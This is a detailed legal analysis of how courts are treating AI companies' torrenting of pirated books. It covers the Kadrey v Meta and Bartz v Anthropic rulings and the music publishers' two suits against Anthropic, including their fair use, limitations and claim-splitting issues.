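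He had two main reasons. Meta already had to answer the same claim from Entrepreneur Media, so the addition would cause it little extra trouble. And if he later certified a class on the distribution claim and a jury rejected that claim, absent authors might lose the right to bring the contributory one. The contributory claim was potentially stronger because Meta might have a defence to direct distribution, based on how torrenting works, that would not apply to it. The music publishers' original complaint had the same gap.

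Meta had already asserted in February 2026 that any uploading was also fair use. Van der Sar writes in *Rightsholders Can’t Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta’s Seeding Defense* that the company describes uploading as "part-and-parcel" of a fair purpose and an inherent feature of BitTorrent. Meta says torrenting was more efficient and reliable than the alternatives, and was the only way to get Anna's Archive in bulk.

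The argument extends Judge Chhabria's reasoning a long way, because he excused copies that Meta made for its own training, while uploading gives copies to strangers who may just want a free book. Convenience is also a weak reason for handing out other people's work. The argument would be stronger if Meta could prove that it had no other practical way to get the files and could not have turned uploading off. But in his 2025 order, Judge Chhabria cited testimony that users can change BitTorrent's default settings so that leeching (uploading during a download) does not always occur.

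Three other companies suing Meta tried to test this by asking how its competitors had torrented. In August 2026, Chicken Soup for the Soul, the academic publisher Cognella and John Carreyrou's company Cambronne subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the torrent programs they had used since 2019. Both resisted. Anthropic's lawyers argued that such programs differ in their default upload settings, whether users can change them, and how far they can suppress uploading.

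Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson sided with OpenAI and Anthropic, reasoning that the plaintiffs' experts could examine the software themselves. But on 11 September he ordered Meta to give the *Kadrey* authors the command histories of every server it had used for torrenting. These logs record what operators typed and may show how Meta set up its software.

If torrent programs differ as much as Anthropic's lawyers said in that dispute, the publishers cannot prove uploading in their own case from BitTorrent's general design alone. But Anthropic would find it harder to argue later that uploading was unavoidable.

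Judge Chhabria has not yet decided whether Meta's uploading was lawful. Under a schedule he set in March 2026, the authors' opening brief for summary judgment is due on 11 December, and the hearing is set for 25 February 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*.

### One songbook under both approaches

Suppose an AI company torrented a songbook of a hundred songs in 2021. Its engineers used forty of the songs in an experimental model and never used the other sixty. The company later stopped training on pirated books but kept the file.

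| Act | Judge Alsup's approach | Judge Chhabria's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Not fair use if the company was building a general library. He left open the case of a download made solely for training. | Fair use if the company downloaded the book for training and the training was itself fair. |
| Retained copy | Needs its own justification. Past training on part of the book does not supply one. | Probably covered while the company still needs the file for training. He did not decide what happens afterwards. |
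| Upload | He did not decide this. | A separate question, which he left for later. |

The two judges' approaches differ most clearly on the sixty unused songs. Judge Alsup would ask the company to justify taking them, and it could not point to any training. Judge Chhabria would probably excuse the whole download if the company took the book for training, because he did not require Meta to show that it had trained on every copy.

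It is harder to say how Judge Chhabria's approach would treat the retained file. Storing a file does not make a new copy, so keeping it matters mainly as evidence of why the company downloaded the book. Meta had no general library to explain. A company that kept everything indefinitely, as Anthropic planned to, would find it harder to persuade a judge that training had been its only purpose.

Under this approach, Anthropic's denial that it trained commercial models on its torrented books would not necessarily defeat its fair use defense. Judge Chhabria accepted an exploratory download as part of training, so using the books to train research models might be enough. But the defendant has to prove fair use, so Anthropic would need to produce the records of its experiments that it did not put forward in *Bartz*.

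### Separate copies or a single project

The best argument for Judge Alsup's approach starts from the rule that copyright requires the owner's permission for each reproduction. A good reason for making one copy does not automatically justify making another. "A separate justification was required for each use," he wrote, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025). An AI company has to pay for its computers and electricity however original its product is, and it is hard to see why it should not also pay for books that are on sale.

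The older cases give this argument some support. But Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California distinguished *Sega v. Accolade* and a similar video game case, *Sony v. Connectix*, because Accolade and Connectix had bought the products they copied. Their purpose excused the copies they made afterwards, but neither court was asked whether it could also excuse stealing the product.

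One practical argument for Judge Chhabria's approach is that hardly anyone downloads a book just to download it. If a court looks at the download alone, the purpose will always seem to be getting a free copy, and the defence will fail before the court considers what the person did with the book. The researcher in his example would lose along with Meta. That would come close to the authorised-copy rule from *Atari*, which no federal appeals court has adopted in the three decades since, according to Meta's *Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Certify Partial Summary Judgment Order* (2026).

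The precedents for this approach are weaker than they look. Judge Chhabria declined to apply *Sega* and *Connectix* when he considered the nature of the authors' books. The companies in those cases had copied software to reach functional elements that copyright does not protect, while Meta wanted the expression in the books. He cited *Connectix* only on the number of copies a fair user may make. The remaining precedent, *Google Books*, supports looking at the purpose of an intermediate copy, but Google scanned books that libraries already owned, so the case does not settle whether a good purpose can excuse copying from a pirated source.

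Both judges also cited *Warhol*, but that decision does not tell a court whether a download and the training that follows have different purposes.

Meta argued in its 2026 brief that the two rulings do not conflict. It said the judges had applied the same law to different facts, since Anthropic built a general library and Meta did not. This is partly right. Judge Alsup expressly declined to rest his decision on his broad statement that piracy is inherently infringing, and Judge Chhabria might well have ruled against a company that collected books for any future use. But Judge Chhabria cited the *Bartz* order as contrary authority on this point, so he at least saw a disagreement about law.

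The US Copyright Office took a position between the two in a pre-publication report of May 2025, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3: Generative AI Training*. Meta's brief quotes the Office as writing that the knowing use of a pirated dataset "should weigh against fair use without being determinative". According to Meta, a footnote to that passage cites cases in which courts found fair use even though the defendant had started from an unauthorised copy.

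The Office's view does not bind judges. It is stricter than Judge Chhabria's, since he gave the source of the books almost no weight on the evidence he had, but it does not support a rule that piracy always defeats the defence. A court that followed it could count the piracy against Anthropic but would still have to weigh the company's purpose and the effect on the market for songbooks.

### What other courts have decided

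Judge Lee, who is hearing both the publishers' suits, has ruled on a torrenting claim in another case. The adult film companies Strike 3 Holdings and Counterlife Media accuse Meta of torrenting at least 2,396 of their films, 6,008 times in all, between 2018 and 2025. Meta asked Lee to dismiss the case, partly because the companies had not shown which AI models Meta had trained on the films.

In the *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026), dated 11 June, Judge Lee held that the film companies did not have to allege that Meta had trained on their works. Meta had relied on two earlier rulings, in cases against Google and over the Mosaic language models, where judges required plaintiffs to allege this of the developer. Judge Lee explained that those plaintiffs were suing over copies made during training, while the film companies were suing over the torrenting, which was itself the alleged act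 of reproduction and distribution.

The decision helps the publishers because it allows a plaintiff to bring an acquisition claim without proving anything about training. It does not show that Judge Lee prefers Judge Alsup's view of fair use. She decided only whether the complaint was adequate, and Meta did not dispute at that stage that uploading and downloading infringe. An acquisition claim can be separate from training even if the defence to it depends on training. She also cited *Kadrey* as an authority. She has yet to rule on fair use in the publishers' first suit, which was due for argument on 21 October 2026, according to The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026).

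The *Kadrey* authors tried to take the issue to the Ninth Circuit in June 2026. MLex's *Authors seek to appeal US ruling* (2026) reported that they called it "a pivotal question of law that no court of appeals has addressed". Meta replied that the authors had waited almost a year and wanted to appeal one of the easier parts of the ruling while saving market dilution for later.

Judge Chhabria refused permission for an immediate appeal on 8 July, but he called the question "a difficult one" and wrote that "Judge Alsup's opinion makes a good point", in the order quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026). He expected to enter a final judgment in at least one of his Meta cases before long, and wanted the Ninth Circuit to consider the downloading question together with the other disputes about AI training.

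Another appeals court could take up the question. Elsevier and a plaintiff named Hobbs have filed separate proposed class actions against Meta in New York, raising many of the same claims as *Kadrey*. Meta said in the Elsevier case that it intended to seek a transfer to California. If either case stays in New York, any appeal would go to the Second Circuit, whose *Google Books* decision Judge Chhabria relied on. The Second Circuit would not have to follow the Ninth, so the two courts could give different answers.

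## August to October 2025: the failed attempt to add piracy to the first suit

When Judge Alsup certified the *Bartz* class in July 2025, the publishers' first suit was almost two years old and made no claim about torrenting. Less than four weeks later, the publishers asked Judge Lee for permission to add one. She refused in October because they had not investigated the matter diligently. The publishers then filed the second suit. Because of this history, a court could find that the piracy claim came too late or that it belonged in the first suit.

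### The first suit before the piracy claim

Eight publishers filed the first suit in Tennessee on 18 October 2023, and it moved to California the following year. They listed 500 songs, later reduced to 499. Their claims covered training, Claude's output, infringement by Claude's users and the removal of copyright management information (CMI). The publishers traced the lyrics mainly to website text in large third-party datasets such as Common Crawl and The Pile.

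In March 2025 Judge Lee refused to order Anthropic to stop using the publishers' lyrics for training while the case continued. The proposed order would have covered hundreds of thousands of songs, including ones the publishers had yet to acquire, and Anthropic would have had no clear way of knowing which lyrics to avoid. The publishers also had no evidence of lost licensing deals, according to *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb.

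The next day Judge Lee dismissed the contributory, vicarious and CMI claims. The publishers had written only that unidentified users "might" ask Claude for lyrics, and at the hearing they appeared to accept that they or their investigators had typed at least some of the prompts in their examples. She gave them 30 days to revise the complaint but told them not to add new claims without permission.

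In October 2025, Judge Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the revised complaint to proceed, inferring from Anthropic's guardrails that the company knew about specific infringements. The publishers alleged that Anthropic had collected prompts and answers containing lyrics to improve the guardrails, and that it was notified whenever a user's request for lyrics triggered one. For their claim about copyright management information (CMI), they alleged that Anthropic had chosen one text-extraction tool over another because it removed copyright notices more thoroughly. *Concord Music v. Anthropic I Second Amended Complaint* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reported that the publishers later dropped the contributory and vicarious claims from the first suit.

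### Why a case about training looked exposed

Those claims were still in doubt in the summer of 2025, when the case rested mainly on training and output. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had put the training claim at risk, and the publishers would lose a central part of their case if Judge Lee agreed with Judge Alsup on training. Anthropic had also agreed in January to keep its guardrails in place, which made new examples of infringing output harder to find.

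A piracy claim offered a way around this problem, and it could also bring in more songs. ChatGPT Is Eating the World pointed out that a copyright owner normally receives one award of statutory damages for each work in a case, however many times the defendant infringed it. For the 499 songs already listed, a piracy claim would therefore have given the publishers another way to win the same award. But each added song could have brought another award, and the publishers expected to add thousands.

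*Concord Music tries to use Bartz book author tactic to get discovery* (2025), from the same blog, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, described the plan as a "playbook" borrowed from the book authors in *Bartz*. The timing supports that reading, although the publishers said they were only responding to new evidence. The plan became more attractive while Judge Lee was considering it, because Anthropic agreed to settle *Bartz* at the end of August.

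### The August motion

The publishers filed their request on 11 August. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to File Second Amended Complaint* (2025) proposed three changes:

- to add the downloads to the existing claim that Anthropic had unlawfully reproduced their songs;
- to add a new claim that Anthropic had distributed the songs by uploading them through BitTorrent;
- to add songs from the pirated books to the list of works.

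The publishers said that Judge Alsup's order of 17 July had first revealed Anthropic's use of BitTorrent. They then checked public sources on what the pirate libraries held, including a LibGen search tool that *The Atlantic* had published in March 2025. They found well over a thousand songbooks, pieces of sheet music and other lyric books in LibGen alone. These included single songs such as "Tiny Dancer" and collections such as *Best of Coldplay for Big-Note Piano*.

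To limit the delay, the publishers suggested dealing with the case in stages. Both sides had already asked for two more months to gather evidence, and the publishers thought this would be long enough to investigate the torrenting itself. They would identify the additional songs within three months of receiving Anthropic's files, and arguments over who owned those songs could wait.

The main obstacle was that Judge Lee's deadline for changes to the complaint had passed on 2 December 2024. Under the federal rules, a party that misses such a deadline must first show good cause, which depends mainly on whether it was diligent. If it succeeds, the court then applies a much more generous rule and usually allows the amendment unless it would cause undue prejudice or delay, is in bad faith, or would be futile.

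### What the publishers could have known

Anthropic argued that the publishers had known enough for a year. The dispute turned on a short series of events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March 2024 | The publishers ask Anthropic to identify every dataset used to train Claude. |
| 19 August 2024 | The book authors file *Bartz*, alleging that Anthropic used pirated books. |
| August 2024 | Anthropic asks the court to treat the two cases as related, and the publishers object. |
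| 2 December 2024 | The deadline for amending the publishers' complaint passes. |
| 25 April 2025 | The publishers file a revised complaint without a piracy claim. |
| 23 June 2025 | Judge Alsup describes the downloads from pirate libraries in his fair use order. |
| 17 July 2025 | Judge Alsup describes Anthropic's use of BitTorrent in his class certification order. |
| 11 August 2025 | The publishers ask to add the piracy claim. |

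What the publishers told the court in August 2024 hurt them most. Anthropic had wanted the court to treat *Bartz* and the publishers' case as related. The publishers replied that the cases involved "different sources of data", and they cited the paragraphs of the *Bartz* complaint that described the pirated collections. They said their own case was about sources such as Common Crawl, YouTube and licensed lyrics sites. The court kept the cases separate. A year later, Anthropic's *Defendant's Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to File Second Amended Complaint* (2025) called the proposed amendment a "bait and switch".

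The publishers answered that the *Bartz* complaint had not accused Anthropic of using BitTorrent. A footnote in the complaint said only that collections such as LibGen circulate through BitTorrent. This is a fair point about uploading, because a company that downloads a pirate library from an ordinary server does not normally send the books to anyone else. The publishers could hardly have brought a distribution claim without knowing how Anthropic had obtained the files.

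That answer is much weaker on downloading. The *Bartz* complaint alleged that Anthropic had downloaded books from pirate collections, so a publisher that licenses songbooks had good reason to wonder whether its own were among them. When the publishers finally looked, they found examples in less than four weeks. They could have done the same before the December deadline, even if the convenient search tool did not yet exist.

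### The charge that Anthropic hid the torrenting

The publishers blamed their delay on Anthropic. In March 2024 they had asked the company in a written question, Interrogatory 6, to describe each dataset used to train Claude and say whether the dataset contained song lyrics. Anthropic answered in April 2024 and amended its answer twice that year without mentioning the torrented books. It had also agreed in August 2024 to hand over documents about the use of lyrics in training.

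Anthropic replied that it had objected from the start that the question was too broad. It said that checking every dataset for lyrics would have been an enormous task, so it had named the three sources most likely to contain them and offered to discuss others. The publishers did not complain about this answer for nearly eight months.

In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding Evidence of Anthropic's Torrenting of Publishers' Works* (2025), Anthropic also said it had handed over at least 91 documents that mentioned LibGen or PiLiMi. The publishers had quoted from one of them in their April 2025 complaint.

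Neither account is wholly convincing, and the charge of deliberate concealment remains an allegation. Anthropic answered a question about "each dataset" narrowly by leaving out millions of pirated books, and a library with more than a thousand songbooks was an obvious place to find lyrics. It may have had a technical reason for the omission, since it says it never trained a commercial Claude model on books from LibGen or PiLiMi. But a company trying to conceal its use of LibGen would be unlikely to hand over dozens of documents naming it. Those documents may not have revealed the torrenting, but they gave the publishers a reason to ask.

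### Anthropic's "Bartz II" objection

Anthropic also argued, in its written opposition of 25 August, that the amendment would turn a case about lyrics into another case about pirated books and "fundamentally transform this case at the eleventh hour". ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported that the company called this "Bartz II", a label that does not appear in the opposition.

Eight weeks then remained for gathering evidence. Anthropic said it would need ownership records for every new song and experts on how torrenting works. It could not simply reuse its work from *Bartz*, because the plaintiffs in that case had not brought a distribution claim. The fair use defence would also require evidence about the market for songbooks and sheet music, which neither case had examined.

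The publishers had a helpful precedent in *Kadrey*, where in January 2025 Judge Chhabria let the plaintiffs add claims about Meta's torrenting after similar evidence emerged. He decided that the need for more evidence was not serious prejudice. But the publishers weakened their position in September by asking for another two months. In August they had told Judge Lee that the amendment would not alter the nature of the case, but now they said it would "significantly impact" the scope of the evidence, according to Anthropic's *Defendant's Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Extend Case Deadlines* (2025). They had also asked Anthropic to search the files of nine more people, including its chief executive and president.

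### The September discovery order

Before the court ruled, the publishers asked for everything Anthropic had produced in *Bartz* about the torrenting. They argued that the material was relevant to their existing claim that Anthropic had copied lyrics for training. Anthropic said the publishers were trying to investigate a claim they did not yet have permission to bring.

Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, gave each side part of what it wanted on 8 September. She ordered Anthropic to hand over the following material within three days:

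- the text and catalogue data from its LibGen and PiLiMi collections;
- the unredacted briefs on fair use and class certification from *Bartz*, apart from the authors' personal information.

Anthropic had offered to produce this material if the judge declined to postpone the dispute. She also ordered Anthropic to give a new, sworn answer to Interrogatory 6. The broader request for documents about Anthropic's use of BitTorrent had to wait for Judge Lee's decision on the amendment, as PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026) explained.

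The order was more useful for proving downloading than uploading. The publishers could use the text and the catalogues to check which songbooks Anthropic held, but neither would show how much data Anthropic had sent to other BitTorrent users.

The publishers had already said in a brief that if they lost, they would have to "file their new claims in a separate action", as Bloomberg Law's *Music Firms Threaten Anthropic With New Suit Including Piracy Claim* (2025) reported on 3 September. They warned that this would split closely related claims between two cases and waste the court's time.

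### The October refusal

Judge Lee heard the motion on 8 October and rejected it from the bench. The written order denies the motion for reasons stated at the hearing, without explaining them (PayAuthors, *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims*, 2026), so the best public evidence of her thinking comes from reporters who followed the hearing.

In *Anthropic won't face US claims over shadow libraries from music publishers*, Miller (2025) quotes her as saying, "I don't see any diligence in terms of exploring this theory." Bloomberg Law's report, quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, also attributed the decision to the publishers' failure to investigate the downloading. Anthropic has since cited four passages of the hearing transcript for the same point.

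Judge Lee gave both sides three more weeks, until 12 November, to gather evidence on the existing claims. When the publishers later sought more evidence about the torrenting, Judge van Keulen wrote that Judge Lee had made clear that Anthropic's "method of collection" was not an issue in the first suit.

Judge Lee refused the request because of its timing and did not decide whether Anthropic had downloaded the songbooks, whether fair use could excuse it, or whether the publishers could sue separately. The decision seems sound on downloading, given how the publishers had used the *Bartz* allegations in 2024, but on uploading a more lenient judge might have accepted that they had learned something important in July 2025. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World called the result surprising and asked whether it would also prevent a new lawsuit.

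### The three-year limit

A copyright owner has three years to sue after a claim "accrues". If the period began on the day of each download, it ran out in June 2024 for LibGen and July 2025 for PiLiMi, so the second suit, which the publishers filed in January 2026, came too late for both.

The Ninth Circuit usually applies a discovery rule instead, under which the three years begin when the owner discovers the infringement or reasonably should have discovered it. In *Oracle v. Hewlett Packard Enterprise* (2020), the court held that an owner with reason to suspect infringement has a duty to investigate, so an owner who does nothing cannot delay the deadline by claiming ignorance.

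Judge Lee's remark about diligence is less damaging under this rule than it first looks, because she was considering whether the publishers should have acted in time for a December 2024 deadline. The limitations question is whether they should have discovered the downloads before 28 January 2023, three years before they filed the second suit. The publishers could have been at fault for missing the 2024 deadline even if they could not have been expected to discover the downloads by January 2023.

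In the amendment dispute, Anthropic's main evidence of notice was the *Bartz* complaint of August 2024. Anthropic also cited an August 2023 *Atlantic* article about pirated books in AI training. Under the discovery rule, the publishers had until August 2026 to sue if the article should have prompted them to investigate, or until August 2027 if the *Bartz* complaint was the first real warning. To defeat the claim under that rule, Anthropic would need evidence that should have alerted the publishers even earlier, before Claude was publicly available.

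A greater danger is that the Supreme Court could reject the discovery rule itself. In *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024), the majority assumed without deciding that the rule applied to copyright claims, and three dissenting justices thought it almost certainly did not. Without the rule, claims over the 2021 and 2022 downloads would probably be too late. Anthropic's keeping the files would not change that, although the publishers might still sue over any copies it made from them after January 2023.

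A court can sometimes treat a new claim as though the plaintiff had included it in the original complaint, if it arises from the same conduct. The publishers filed their original complaint in October 2023, less than three years after the earliest download. If Judge Lee had allowed the amendment, they could have argued that their piracy claim was in time even without the discovery rule. That argument might have failed, particularly for songs missing from the original list, but they cannot make it in a separate lawsuit.

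### Splitting one claim between two suits

A plaintiff normally has to bring all parts of a claim in one lawsuit. The rule against claim splitting lets a court dismiss or pause a second suit that duplicates one still in progress. Once the first suit has ended in a final judgment on the merits, claim preclusion bars the same parties, and others closely connected to them, from suing again on the same claim, including on legal theories they could have raised the first time.

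A "claim" in this sense is broader than a count in a complaint. To decide whether two suits involve the same one, courts in the Ninth Circuit consider:

- whether they arise from the same core set of facts, which usually matters most;
- whether they would use substantially the same evidence;
- whether they concern infringement of the same right;
- whether the second suit could undo rights established in the first.

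A similar precedent, *Adams v. California Department of Health Services* (2007), could hurt the publishers. The plaintiff asked too late to add claims to her lawsuit, and when the judge refused, she filed them in a new one. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the second suit, reasoning that a plaintiff should not be able to escape a ruling on a late amendment by filing again.

In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Administrative Motion to Consider Whether Cases Should Be Related* (2026), filed five days after the second complaint, the publishers say their two suits are about different events. Only eight of the second suit's nineteen plaintiffs took part in the first, and Amodei and Mann were not defendants in it. Of the 714 songs in the torrenting count, 145 are also in the first suit. None of the 20,517 songs in the training and output counts is in the first suit, and the publishers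 say these counts concern Claude models that Anthropic trained and released later.

When Anthropic asked Judge Lee in March to put the second suit on hold, it argued that both suits rested on "the same core facts and legal theories" (Anthropic, 2026). In a reply brief at the end of that month, Anthropic (2026) added that the eleven new plaintiffs were all corporate affiliates of the original ones. That weakens the publishers' argument about the parties, since a court may treat closely connected companies as one.

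But Anthropic was mainly describing the training, output and CMI claims, and it accepted that torrenting was different. When the publishers argued that the first suit would not resolve their torrenting claims, Anthropic answered "Fair enough" and wrote that they "can pursue" those claims separately, after the first suit. The company would now find it difficult to argue that the publishers had no right to do so. It had also defeated the amendment by telling Judge Lee that torrenting would transform the first suit, and courts can stop a party that won with one position from later taking the opposite one.

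The publishers have changed their position too. In 2025 they called the torrenting "plainly relevant" to their existing training claim and warned that separate suits would split closely related matters. By March 2026, in the brief by Concord Music Group (2026) opposing Anthropic's request, they were calling it "separate acts of infringement". Anthropic could quote their earlier words against them, especially over the 145 songs that appear in both suits. The publishers might answer that Anthropic's concealment kept the claim out of the first suit, since courts recognise an exception when a defendant's fraud caused the omission. Judge Lee's view of the publishers' diligence would make that exception harder to use.

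Claim splitting seems to be a limited threat to the piracy claim. The training claim faces a different risk, because a final decision on an issue can bind the same parties in a later case. If Anthropic proves in the first suit that training on lyrics is fair use, it could try to use that finding against the training claim in the second, which covers 20,517 songs. The finding would not automatically defeat the torrenting claim, which covers 714 songs.

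### Whether Anthropic has used either defence

Anthropic has raised preclusion only in general terms, writing in its March 2026 reply brief that the outcome of the first suit "may have legally preclusive effects" on the second. In the same brief, it invoked the first-to-file rule, which allows a court to pause a later case that overlaps with an earlier one. It did not ask Judge Lee to dismiss the torrenting claim on either ground.

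Anthropic's August 2026 motion did not challenge the torrenting claim, and Music Business Worldwide mentioned neither a limitations defence nor a claim-splitting defence in its account of the motion. Anthropic may still be able to raise both in its answer, the formal response to a complaint. A defendant usually does not have to file an answer until the judge has decided a motion to dismiss. Waiting is riskier for the claim-splitting defence, because a court may conclude that a defendant who let two suits continue side by side had accepted the arrangement.

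Judge Lee does not appear to have ruled on either defence. She came closest in an April 2026 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California on whether to pause the second suit. She wrote that discovery on that suit's new claims should go ahead "regardless of potential developments" in the first suit. That favours the publishers' view that the torrenting claim is distinct, but she was deciding how to manage the two cases and did not apply the test for claim splitting.

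## January 2026: how the second suit builds its piracy claim

The publishers filed their second suit more than three and a half months after Judge Lee refused to let them amend the first. In August 2025 they had tried to add torrenting to that case, which was about lyrics. In the new 48-page complaint, Concord Music Group and the other publishers describe the pirate libraries and the downloads before they turn to Claude's training, and they say that Anthropic's business was "built on piracy". They also sue Amodei and Mann personally, which they had not proposed to do in August.

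### The allegations and their sources

At the start of the complaint, the publishers state that they have personal knowledge of matters about themselves. They allege everything else, including every statement about what Anthropic did, "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for facts that a party believes but has not witnessed. The publishers footnote many of the statements about Anthropic to the *Bartz* record but give no source for others.

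| Allegation | Support the publishers offer |
|---|---|
| Mann torrented about five million books from LibGen in June 2021 | Judge Alsup's rulings |
| Amodei and other leaders approved the LibGen download | Mann's testimony in *Bartz* |
| Anthropic torrented about two million more books from PiLiMi in July 2022 | Judge Alsup's class certification ruling |
| Amodei, Mann and other leaders approved the PiLiMi download | None cited |
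| The files included many hundreds of books containing the publishers' songs | The publishers' search of the libraries' catalogues |
| Anthropic uploaded the same books to other users | The general design of BitTorrent |
| Anthropic kept the files in a permanent library | Judge Alsup's rulings |
| Anthropic probably torrented films and music recordings too | Its long use of BitTorrent |

The case against the two founders relies mostly on Mann's deposition, sworn pretrial testimony he gave on 15 and 18 August 2025. The publishers did not have this evidence when they asked to amend the first suit a few days earlier. They use it to allege that, before Anthropic existed, Amodei and Mann led an effort at OpenAI, where both then worked, to torrent pirated books in 2019 and 2020. Mann allegedly downloaded part of LibGen there and discussed it with Amodei and Tom Brown, another future founder of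 Anthropic.

According to the publishers, Mann then talked to Amodei, chief science officer Jared Kaplan and other leaders before he torrented LibGen for Anthropic in June 2021. The company's Archive Team had called the library a "blatant violation of copyright", and Amodei had called it "sketchy". The publishers say Amodei and others approved the download anyway.

The testimony may be less clear than this account. The publishers cite the same three pages of the transcript for both the conversations at OpenAI and the approval at Anthropic, so their footnotes don't show how much Mann said about each.

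The publishers' allegations about PiLiMi have less support. Judge Alsup quoted a founder's message responding to the discovery of the collection, "just in time!", and an employee's reply, "zlibrary my beloved". These messages show enthusiasm but not who approved the download. When the publishers describe the download, they say only that Anthropic carried it out. In a later paragraph, they allege that Mann torrented from both libraries at Amodei's direction, but they cite no source.

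### The songbooks and the list of 714 songs

The publishers name several of the books they found in the catalogues, including *VH1's 100 Greatest Songs of Rock & Roll*, a guitar transcription of the Rolling Stones' *Let It Bleed*, and songbooks for Elton John, Creedence Clearwater Revival and Harry Styles. The 714 songs include "Wild Horses", "Eye of the Tiger" and "California Gurls". Such books typically carry a printed warning that unauthorised copying is infringement, which the publishers could use as evidence that Anthropic knew what it was taking.

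The list is probably a minimum. The publishers point out that the catalogues they used are not confidential. By January 2026 a magistrate judge had ordered Anthropic to give them the text of its LibGen and PiLiMi files in the first suit, but Anthropic wanted only their lawyers to see it. The publishers replied that the company could not claim confidentiality for pirated copies, according to MLex's *Anthropic says music publishers are pursuing 'Bartz II' in discovery dispute* (2025). This restriction may explain why they used only the catalogues to compile the list for a public complaint. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Stay* (2026), the publishers wrote that the public information had limited the number of songs and that they expected the number to grow.

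A catalogue entry shows that a pirate library held a songbook, but it does not quite prove that Anthropic received the file. In *Bartz*, the plaintiffs could prove receipt by matching the hashes of Anthropic's files with those in the catalogue. The music publishers describe no such matching in their complaint, but they could do it once they are free to use Anthropic's files in the second suit.

### What the claim takes from *Bartz*

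The publishers treat the infringement as complete when the file reaches Anthropic's computers. They call each download an act of "unmistakable, irredeemable infringement". The phrase echoes a broad remark about piracy that Judge Alsup made but did not base his ruling on.

Even without the remark, pleading the claim this way means the publishers do not have to prove which songs went into which model. That would be difficult because Anthropic describes its training data only in general terms. The publishers still have to prove that they own the songs and that Anthropic copied or distributed them.

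It also changes the effect of Anthropic's denial that it trained any commercial Claude model on the LibGen and PiLiMi books. The denial would be a defence to a training claim, but in response to an acquisition claim it removes Anthropic's most useful explanation for the download, leaving the company to rely on research models or some other purpose.

Judge Alsup's actual ruling depended on narrower facts, which the publishers also plead. They allege that Anthropic built a "general-purpose central library", kept the files in the format it had torrented, and stored them whether or not it used them for training. If Judge Lee follows *Bartz*, these facts matter more than the language about irredeemable infringement.

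The music publishers also revive a question that the settlement left unanswered. In August 2025 Judge Alsup complained that the record did not explain why Anthropic had kept all its pirated copies after it switched to buying and scanning books, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial* (2025). The publishers can now ask for that explanation. But they go too far in calling the copying "undisputed" infringement with "no plausible defense of any kind". Anthropic did dispute it, and Judge Alsup had said the company could present its defence at trial.

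The uploading allegation goes beyond *Bartz*, where the class claim concerned only reproduction. A ruling in Anthropic's favor on training would not easily excuse the uploading, because training a model does not require sending songbooks to other people.

Concord Music Group and the other publishers have so far offered only general proof. Their March 2026 brief quotes a 2013 Ninth Circuit decision explaining that each BitTorrent user both downloads and uploads pieces of a file. This explanation does not show how Anthropic had set up its own program.

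The publishers also allege that Anthropic helped keep BitTorrent and the pirate libraries going, since both "only exist as long as they have users". This allegation fits *Kadrey* better than *Bartz*. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria wrote that such help could weigh against fair use, but the authors suing Meta had no evidence of it. The music publishers haven't offered any yet either, but making the allegation gives them a reason to look for evidence in Anthropic's records.

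### The reasons the publishers gave

On the day they filed, the publishers said in a statement that Anthropic's infringement of songs "taken from notorious pirate sites" had compelled them to sue. The statement, which appears in Music Business Worldwide's *UMG sues Anthropic for $3bn over 'brazen' copyright infringement of 20,000+ songs*, then added that the case "also addresses" training and output. It ended with a total of more than 20,000 songs and more than $3 billion in potential damages. A reader could easily think the $3 billion was for the piracy, but almost all of those songs come from the training and output list.

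In the complaint, they cited their late discovery of the torrenting and the refused amendment.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked Judge Lee to put the second suit on hold. Concord Music Group and the other publishers answered that the torrenting claims would remain even if Anthropic won on fair use in the first suit. They cited the $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement as a sign that the harm was "hardly trivial". They also said that the downloads were four to five years old and that Anthropic's witnesses were already forgetting details.

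The publishers gave these points as reasons to avoid delay, not as their motives for suing. But their brief makes clear that they think the piracy claim would survive even if they lost on training.

### The reasons other people inferred

Commentators had drawn that conclusion as soon as the publishers filed. *Shadow Library Strategy strikes again* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, counted sixteen citations of *Bartz* in the complaint and said the publishers had copied the authors' successful strategy. The blog also noted that two of the publishers' law firms, Oppenheim + Zebrak and Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman, had worked for the *Bartz* plaintiffs. This overlap helps explain why the complaint follows the *Bartz* record so closely, but it is weaker evidence of motive, since any competent lawyer would have used rulings that described the same downloads by the same company.

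The rulings alone were a strong reason to hedge. By January 2026 two judges in the district had found that training on books was fair use on the evidence before them, but only one had excused the downloads. The law firm Baker Donelson, reviewing the 2025 decisions, concluded that courts were increasingly receptive to training on lawfully acquired data and "uniformly intolerant of piracy". "Uniformly" is too strong, given Judge Chhabria's ruling for Meta, but a plaintiff choosing between a training claim and a piracy claim would have reached the same practical conclusion.

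Another likely reason for the piracy claim is that it helps to prove wilfulness, which the publishers allege under every copyright count and which raises the maximum statutory damages. Wilfulness is harder to show for training, because Anthropic can say that the law was unsettled and that Judge Alsup later agreed with it. That answer is less convincing for a download from a site that the chief executive had allegedly called sketchy. The alleged history at OpenAI also supports wilfulness, because it suggests that the founders knew what LibGen was before they started Anthropic.

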